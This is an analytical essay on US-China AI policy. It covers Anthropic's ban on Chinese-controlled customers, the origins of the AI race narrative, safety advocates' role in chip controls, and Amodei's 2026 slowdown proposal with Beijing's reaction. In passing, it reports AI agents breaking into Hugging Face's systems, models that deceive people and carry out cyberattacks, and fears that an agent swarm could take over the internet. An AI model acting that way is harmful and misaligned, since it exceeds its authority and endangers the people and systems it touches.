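Anthropic's stated reason was also about law. It said that Chinese authorities can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of "the personal preferences of the individuals at those companies". This wording allows that Chinese managers might want to refuse. Anthropic added that such companies might use distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, to catch up and compete with American firms. Preventing that would help Anthropic commercially, though it was also turning away paying customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the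 Senate for Anthropic, said no other frontier AI company had gone so far.

The announcement was worded less carefully than the rule. It referred to "adversarial nations like China", and a nation includes its people. Fifteen days later Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had helped develop Claude, resigned. According to Tech Buzz China (2026), he studied physics at Tsinghua and Stanford before joining Anthropic in October 2024. (A different Yao Shunyu, whose name ends in a different Chinese character, went from OpenAI to Tencent.)

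Yao (2025) explained why he left Anthropic in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, a post on his own website. He attributed about 40% of the decision to his strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", and singled out the recent announcement that called China an adversarial nation. The other 60% was more complicated, and he said he couldn't discuss most of it because it involved internal information. He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with the description of China, but he saw no way to stay. He joined Google DeepMind on 29 September.

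The resignation is weaker evidence of prejudice than it might seem. Yao didn't accuse anyone at Anthropic of racism, and he still recommended the company as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI. More than half of his reasons are unknown. But his resignation does show that the wording did some harm, which Anthropic could have avoided by writing "adversarial governments" without weakening its case for the ban. Chhabra's testimony three months later warned about the "Chinese Communist Party (CCP)" closing the gap, wording that at least names the decision-makers.

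### A government and its people

Advocates who worry about China usually reply that they object to its government and have nothing against Chinese people. Amodei gives this reply in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which lists the groups most likely to use AI to seize power and puts the Chinese Communist Party first. His reasons are that China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. "I am not singling out China out of animus to them in particular," he writes. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, and says he greatly admires and respects them and supports the country's dissidents.

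Anyone accused of prejudice would offer such compliments, so the rest of his list is stronger evidence against the charge. He puts democracies with advanced AI second, because their governments could turn it on their own citizens. Other autocracies with large data centres come third, and AI companies, including his own, come fourth. He also names Taiwan as a democracy that AI should help to defend. Most people in Taiwan have Chinese ancestry, and someone who feared Chinese people as such would be unlikely to suggest giving them better weapons.

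*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the argument strange. If the Chinese people are most likely to suffer, it isn't obvious why an American company should therefore help the US government develop weapons. A state can be brutal at home without wanting to conquer anyone. Amodei answers that a country with a big enough lead in AI could overpower the others, and that nobody should take that chance with an autocracy. Whether he is right depends on what Beijing wants and how much power AI would give it. People can reasonably argue about this, and someone could get the answer wrong without being prejudiced.

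A more awkward problem for Amodei is that measures against a government usually affect its people too. Anthropic's ban applies equally to an engineer in Shenzhen who hates the Party and one who belongs to it, though by Amodei's own account neither has any say in what the government does. Most economic sanctions, including those on Russia, have this defect, and it doesn't make them racist. But saying "we only object to the government" explains the motive for such measures without acknowledging some of their effects.

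### How to tell the difference

One way to test a warning is to ask whether it rests on what a government does or on what a people is supposedly like. McInerney worries about commentators who treat political and economic policies as the natural product of a culture. Cruz did this in June 2026, when he said that Chinese AI would spread "the Chinese values of surveillance, of espionage, of propaganda", according to Townhall (2026). He later referred to "a communist government" in the same remarks, so he may have meant the Party's values. Still, his wording implies that Chinese people value surveillance, though they are the ones under it. Anthropic's claim about Chinese law does better on this test, because readers can check what the law requires and the claim would no longer hold if Beijing repealed the law.

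Another test is whether the speaker would say the same about any state that behaved the same way. In an example from Povolny, critics of DeepSeek's R1 pointed out that it wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, while in January 2025 Google's Gemini would list Xi's human rights abuses but refused similar questions about Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A government that orders censorship is worse than a company that avoids controversy, but someone who objects to AI models refusing political questions should object in both cases.

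Anthropic has been fairly consistent, since it barred Russia, North Korea and Iran as well as China. McInerney says politicians portray China as more ominous than Britain or Germany, but Britain and Germany are democracies allied with the United States, so the contrast is weak evidence of prejudice. Only China combines an autocratic government with AI nearly as good as America's, so nobody can observe how Amodei would treat a white autocracy in the same position.

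The American government can give AI companies orders too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, anywhere, access to two of its most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them and locked out its own foreign employees (Homeland Security News Wire, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June after negotiations. Forcing a company to withhold a model is different from forcing it to hand over data to spies, and Chinese companies would probably find it harder to negotiate with their government. Even so, a European customer could reasonably ask whether Washington might cut off its access to American AI.

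The remaining test is how a warning affects Chinese researchers abroad, and here McInerney's concern has the most direct evidence. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. She says that about 88% of the people it prosecuted were of Chinese origin, and that very few of the cases succeeded. A campaign against Chinese espionage would probably find more suspects with ties to China, so the 88% is weaker evidence of prejudice than it may seem. The failed cases are more troubling because they suggest that prosecutors often acted on thin evidence. McInerney says these cases left many scholars of Chinese descent afraid to apply for federal funding. Seth (2026), in *'China Initiative 2.0'*, reports that immigration lawyers and activists think the Trump administration has since stepped up its targeting of Chinese scientists.

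An argument can pass the other tests and still fail this one. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the Energy Department to ban all Chinese citizens from America's national laboratories, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. About 3,200 had received clearance to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that no amount of vetting would be enough, because Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services and Beijing intimidates people overseas. This treats every Chinese citizen as a suspect because of their government's conduct. Anthropic made much the same legal argument about companies, but a subsidiary is under its owner's control, while a physicist who has lived in New Mexico for ten years may want nothing to do with Beijing.

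Safety advocates have recently come close to the same thing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about superintelligence, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave no evidence, and Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*. Coxon did refuse to name suspects and said he didn't want a witch hunt. When the host brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider Chen a spy. But he predicted a ban on Chinese nationals, which he called a little sad "because they're my friends", as Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports.

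At least one government has very likely tried to place a spy in companies this important, and the 90% figure may be right. But making the claim without naming anyone leaves every Chinese colleague under suspicion. UDN cites an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, slightly more than the 37% who are American. Coxon attributed China's speed to "copying and stealing" from the United States. Some Chinese companies may well have copied American models, but his explanation is hard to accept when Chinese scientists did a good deal of the American research.

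Driving Chinese AI researchers away would work against the goal of staying ahead of China. 24tv.ua's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу* describes a Carnegie Endowment study that followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers and found 87 still in the United States six years later. The Chinese government is worried enough about losing talent to require some AI engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before traveling abroad.

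Companies can protect their secrets without banning employees by nationality. Homeland Security News Wire recommends clear rules for vetting foreign staff based on the risk of what they can access, such as model weights or tests of dangerous capabilities. Coxon complains that the AI companies don't run any background checks on employees, and NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he wants to make them mandatory. Checking everyone with access to the weights might catch Chinese agents as well as Americans who are deep in debt and have found a buyer for the weights.

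## Did safety advocates help create the idea of an AI race with China?

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are racing to build decisive AI and that the winner will dominate. Some critics on the left blame AI safety advocates for spreading it. The critics have a point about one part of the narrative, the idea that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the world permanently. But technology firms and defence contractors were warning Washington about Chinese AI years before most politicians had heard of AI safety.

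The fullest history is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in the spring of 2026. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper that the article's author wrote with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and two others. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the organisations in the story.

### Who promoted the race

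In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The think tank CSIS and Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as important as the space race.

Mark Zuckerberg used China as an argument against regulation as early as 2018. At a Senate hearing prompted by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' data, he said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

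Companies that sold AI to the military wanted the government to spend more on it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Alex Karp of Palantir said if America didn't own AI, China and Russia would. Scale signed a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that America had to win the "AI War".

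These arguments were about weapons, facial recognition and market share, and making them didn't require a belief in superintelligence. OpenAI was an exception. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI presented itself as a safety-minded company, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it $30 million.

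Joe Biden's administration made the race with China government policy. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. After ChatGPT, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give a lasting advantage to the first country to have it. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior people had returned to the subject of China.

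Trump kept the idea of a race with China but changed what counted as winning. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. If AGI isn't close, there is less reason to deny China chips and more reason to sell them. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The administration later let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that even the US government hasn't consistently been racing.

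Trump's officials dropped most of what safety advocates had added to the race narrative but kept talking about beating China, so the narrative can persist without those advocates.

### Was China racing for superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the idea dangerous because it could come true if enough people believe it.

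He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out some of the evidence in The Wire China. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the leadership mainly wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. The government's broadest AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt the technology, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer points out that the state hasn't gathered the country's compute into one place, which a serious national project would require. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models will ever lead to AGI, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world.

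Other evidence suggests that China is competing to lead in AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heads of DeepSeek and the AI company Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, and that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues count the lack of nuclear-style secrecy as a sign that no race is under way, but China now makes some AI engineers ask permission to go abroad.

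Xi's language shows that China is competing in AI, which ÓhÉigeartaigh doesn't deny. But a country can want the best chips and models for the same reasons it wants the best cars, so this language doesn't show that Xi expects a superintelligence to decide the competition.

A weakness in ÓhÉigeartaigh's case is that the United States would also fail some of his tests. The US government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either. He and Loke say that American companies are doing the racing. Chinese companies have announced the same goal, and the main difference is money. American firms attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, while Chinese firms attracted $9.3 billion. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American controls, so their restraint may reflect limited resources more than choice. A supporter of the controls could reasonably count this restraint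 as a success.

Outsiders also have to guess at Beijing's intentions from speeches and published rules, because the leadership debates in private. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a strategy for hospitals and factories, though its data centres would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues still judged in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race, and that seems right for the state. They add that Beijing might feel forced into a race if it came to believe the American account.

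### What safety advocates added

Nick Bostrom supplied the key idea, a "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term means a lead in technology big enough to let its owner dominate the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the possibility of such an advantage as the first hidden premise in the case for racing. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a writer on Chinese technology says that learning the term made Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand, but doubts the idea.

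As Amadori and colleagues explain it, once AI can do AI research, the country with the best AI improves it fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and defences, until it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. Coming second could therefore mean permanent defeat, unlike in an ordinary technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh accepts that a leader might at some point be able to lock in its advantage this way, but he denies that China has been acting on the idea.

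Safety advocates also helped to design the chip controls. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Carrick Flynn, also from that institute, wrote a CSET brief in 2020 recommending tighter controls on chip technology. In March 2021, Saif Khan of CSET told the Senate that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips, and recommended working with China to avoid "races to the bottom". He joined Biden's National Security Council the next month. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the October 2022 controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Chhabra later testified to the Senate for Anthropic.

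These careers are good evidence that people worried about AI catastrophe shaped the controls. It is less clear whether Washington would have imposed them without those people. The government's stated reasons in 2022 included China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which would worry defence officials even if they had no fear of AI catastrophe. Eric Schmidt's commission on AI had also recommended tighter controls the year before, though Matheny was a member of it.

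The most influential account of a race to superintelligence came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027 and predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise its importance. He thought a lead of a few months could be decisive, and wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on chips, data centres and power stations. He then started an investment fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and has invested much of its money in chips, data centres and energy.

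Aschenbrenner also presented the race as a safety plan. He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra alignment work during the most dangerous period. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not interfere with the Chinese government if China accepted limits on the technology.

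This plan depends on China not acting as it falls behind. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, that country's rivals have a strong reason to attack before the technology is ready. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war over something they still regard as science fiction, but think leaders might if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that the American government would care about alignment.

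In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing suggests that ideas like his had reached the commission, but doesn't prove he was the source.

Other people in AI safety had been warning against talk of an AI race for years, including Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). ÓhÉigeartaigh has since become the best-known academic critic of the race narrative. Safety advocates therefore helped create the most alarming version of that narrative and also made much of the case against it.

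### Amodei's case for a lead

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. But in July 2023 Dario Amodei told the Senate that pausing American AI would hand the technology's power to adversaries. An early Anthropic pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) set out his plan for a coalition of democracies. Other countries would get a share of AI's benefits if they joined the democratic side. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

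Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei in early 2025 how he had gone from warning about races to supporting export controls. Amodei replied that the two weren't really opposed. He said American companies can slow down together because the same law binds them all, but no law binds both the United States and China. If the two countries are level, he argued, each has good economic and military reasons to keep going, and each must worry that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate.

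If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still lead by eighteen months. When the countries are level, Amodei said, there are "no options".

A country can gain a lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei prefers to slow China down with export controls, because speeding up uses time that developers need for safety work. He expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030, so it hardly mattered to him that China would probably make competitive chips of its own in 10 or 15 years. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

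Amodei thought governments should try to cooperate with China, but guessed that a treaty might make things 10% safer. He thought the existing arguments about AI risk were nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers stop. In his view, only compelling evidence of a danger to both countries could do that, and he told advocates of a pause that finding it should be their "number one task".

His reasoning explains how someone can fear a race and still want to be ahead. However, a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. An American company two years ahead of China may be only a few weeks ahead of its American rivals, and it would lose that lead if it stopped alone for six months. The plan therefore needs a law that makes all the American companies slow down together. Yet Amodei told ChinaTalk that the usual objection to such laws, that China would jump ahead, was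 "absolutely correct". This delays the safety measures until the lead is big enough, and nobody has said how big that is.

The lead may also never get big enough. On a popular leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, though some of that was inevitable because the best models were close to full marks. These percentages don't convert neatly into months, but they don't look like a two-year lead, and they came after more than a year of export controls. Amodei would answer that the controls should be stricter.

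### The dispute among advocates

Safety advocates were already arguing about China before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 Scott Alexander asked his readers to choose between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040, Facebook building it in 2044 and China building it in 2048, with the dates meant only as illustrations. He argued that slowing down the most careful company might delay superintelligence by some years but leave a less careful one in the lead. He thought a deal with China sounded very hard, but when he said this to AI policy people, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

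After the commission recommended its Manhattan Project, effective altruists argued online about whether their own movement was partly responsible. One of them checked the commission's witnesses and found that only CSET had any apparent connection to effective altruism. CSET's two testimonies didn't seem clearly for or against a race. Some remembered CSET as a calming influence that had debunked inflated claims about Chinese AI. Others replied that the export controls were a central example of hawkishness. Some suspected that colleagues who moved to Washington had become more hawkish because seeming soft on China was so damaging there. The argument shows how divided the movement was, but much of it was rumour and personal impression, and it provides little evidence about who influenced the commission.

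The two sides of the same argument also disagreed on the more basic question of how bad a Chinese victory would be. One side thought an AI with the Chinese government's values would be nearly as bad as one that had escaped human control. The other pointed out that China's values presumably include humans existing and having mostly good lives.

Advocates who agree that AI might kill everyone can still disagree about racing China, because they may differ on how bad a future led by Beijing would be compared with extinction. If it would be a tenth as bad, then to be worthwhile, racing would have to cut the chance of a Chinese victory by more than ten percentage points for every point it added to the risk of extinction. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a cut of more than one point would be enough. Advocates may also differ on how much racing adds to the risk of extinction, and those who expect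 alignment to be easy will think it adds little.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply to Amodei's 2026 essay, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doesn't believe that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. He also complains that Amodei in effect commits himself to racing by saying that others will go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz has a point about the framing, because a country can deny a rival chips without declaring a struggle between democracy and autocracy.

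### The race as an argument against safety rules

Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2023, the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* described companies and national security officials using the race to resist rules on competition and privacy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes OpenAI's argument that restricting the use of copyrighted material would damage America's chances in the race. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal.

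Opponents of AI regulation then used the argument about competition with China against safety advocates. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. According to Lawfare, advertisements for the ban said that "we can't let China get the upper hand". That August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, which raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

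Advocates who spent years telling Washington that AI would decide the balance of world power made it easier to believe that regulation would help China. If a lead of a few months could decide that balance, even a short delay for testing looks reckless. But without any help from them, Zuckerberg was citing China as a reason not to regulate in 2018.

The most detailed reply is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up oversight to win the race. He argues that this makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down enough to matter, and the security gained by leading outweighs the new dangers of hasty development.

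Abiri thinks all three are false. Chinese firms catch up quickly because researchers change jobs, many developers publish their models, and better methods keep making training cheaper. He argues that clear rules can help innovation because companies and investors know what to expect. He also argues that removing safeguards makes it easier for attackers to get dangerous tools, including help with biological weapons.

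Abiri's evidence is strongest on the first point, which is a problem for both sides. If Chinese companies can copy an American model within months, deregulation won't give the US a lasting lead, and American safety rules won't give lasting protection, because a dangerous capability would soon appear somewhere the rules don't apply. He is least convincing when he suggests that rules needn't slow anyone down. That may well be true of disclosure and testing, but it can't be true of a cap on the size of training runs, which is meant to slow developers down.

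Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, calls the whole China argument a "self-serving con". Chris Hyams used to run the jobs website Indeed and sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI regulation. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5% of the world's AI compute, and says much of their progress comes from distilling American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. That last point is probably partly right, because without new American models to copy, Chinese developers would have to do more of the hard research themselves. But they could still close the remaining gap before slowing down, so a slowdown by America alone would probably shrink its lead without giving China an equally large one.

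A testing law puts much less at risk than a halt does. If the United States were two years ahead and a law delayed each new model's release by a month while companies continued training the next one, the delay would use up about 4% of the lead. If the lead were only three months, it would use up a third, and the objection would deserve more attention. Hyams also points out that the administration making this objection has reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to China. If the race is close enough that a month of testing could lose it, those sales are a much greater concern.

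## Is the call to slow AI down a plan to contain China?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asks American AI companies to slow down and the American government to slow China down more. Critics think this would help China (e.g. Leavy, 2026, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*), while the Chinese government and its newspapers call it a way to hold China back.

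### What Amodei proposed

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei still thought a slowdown was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI now helps build the next generation of AI, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm that is more capable, but no worse behaved, could take over the entire internet.

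He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what its rivals decide. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes this difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments and find ways to check that everyone was complying.

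China matters well before the last step. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese developers. Slowing down by more than that would put China in front. Amodei therefore wants the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible".

He proposes to do this in three ways:

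- The United States would refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. It would also crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.
- Governments and companies would stop unauthorised distillation of American models.
- AI companies would guard their models' weights better, since anyone who copies the weights gets the whole model without paying to train it.

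Distillation is on the list because it weakens the chip controls. According to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei wrote in a letter that July that distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, so Chinese companies can build better models than their chips would normally allow. He added that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

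Amodei expects these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years if governments and companies carry them out well (quoted in People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). He thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, because Chinese developers would either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily.

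Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the essay general support. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* reports that none of them addressed its proposals on China.

### What Beijing objected to

The fiercest reply came from the Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily. Its editorial of 13 September said that the essay looked like a rational statement about safety but contained a "hidden agenda" against China, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). It said the true aim was to curb Chinese AI, protect an American monopoly and exclude China from the global governance of AI. It also said that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

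The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the next day that all parties should work together on AI. Without accusing anyone by name, Guo warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

The commerce ministry was mainly responding to a separate accusation, which the FBI and two other American agencies had made a few days before the essay appeared. They had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. According to the Associated Press, the ministry called this groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Stan presents another ministry remark, about American "technological hegemony", as a direct reply to Amodei, but it may also have been part of the dispute over distillation.

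The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese experts, whose comments People's Daily Online reprinted. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that cheap Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic. She thought Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his own company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe AI will determine national security, which raises its valuation and keeps competitors out. But he said people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought it was contradictory to propose cooperating with China while trying to widen the lead over it.

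The claim about a hidden agenda is the weakest of these, because someone who says publicly that he wants to hold China back doesn't need a safety campaign as cover. Amodei stated his demands in the essay, and he was already asking for tougher chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, twenty months before he asked American companies to slow down.

Xiao's point about competition is more plausible, because Anthropic would clearly gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. But a company that only wanted protection from China could ask for chip controls and keep building as fast as possible, which is roughly the position of many Americans in the industry. Commercial interest may explain why Anthropic would support the controls, but it is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic would ask for limits on itself.

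Beijing has a stronger case about what the policy would do. Amodei himself says his measures would slow China's progress and widen the gap, so it is fair to call them containment of Chinese AI. But this does not apply to every call for a slowdown, since MIRI and PauseAI want agreements that would bind the United States as well as China.

The Chinese government also has to worry that Washington will accept the controls and ignore the slowdown. Something close to that happened in the autumn of 2026. Trump rejected calls to slow down, but in November his administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Amodei had asked for action on remote access two months earlier. The administration may well have acted independently of him, but either way Beijing faces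 tighter American controls, and Washington hasn't made any American company slow down.

### The quarrel over distillation

Beijing is right that distillation is common. Developers routinely use a large model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The American complaint is that Chinese companies do this with other people's models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese distillation campaigns, about 13 million of them to MiniMax, and in September it accused Alibaba of another 151 million. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reported these figures in December. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it is both the injured party and a competitor, but the American agencies made similar accusations. Beijing accuses Washington of a "double standard". American companies trained their own models on enormous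 amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so a Chinese developer would understandably find their complaint irritating.

Whether or not this is hypocritical, distillation may matter for a slowdown. The think tank IFP has tried to estimate how much it helps China. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months, which would explain why Chinese models are only six or seven months behind. The estimate rests partly on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments, but if it is right, stopping distillation completely could roughly double the American lead.

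It might also make China harder to slow down. If Chinese companies learn from American models soon after release, their progress depends on a steady supply of new ones. In ChinaTalk's example, if American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. Distillation therefore reduces the American lead but also ties China's pace to America's. If China learned to manage without American models, it would be further behind at first, but it would have less reason to slow down when American companies did.

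This doesn't apply to stolen weights. A thief with access to a company's servers can take a model before its release, so delaying the release wouldn't help. Protecting weights is the easiest of Amodei's measures to defend, since China has no fair claim to stolen property and a stolen model could be dangerous in anybody's hands. Distillation is harder to stop. Anthropic says its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

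### Asking a rival to slow down

Xiang's charge of contradiction is too strong, because a country can want a lead in AI as insurance and also want an agreement. The difficulty is in doing both in practice. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by the Associated Press, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its access to compute.

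Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state takes steps to defend itself, and its rival, unable to be sure that the steps are defensive, responds with steps of its own. Both can end up less safe, even if neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

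An American lead in AI intended to buy time for safety research looks the same from Beijing as one intended for domination, because the same chips can help design a medicine or train the software for a drone. The safety motive is harder to believe because of Amodei's earlier essay on DeepSeek, from 2025, in which he suggested that if China couldn't get enough chips, America's temporary lead might become a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI.

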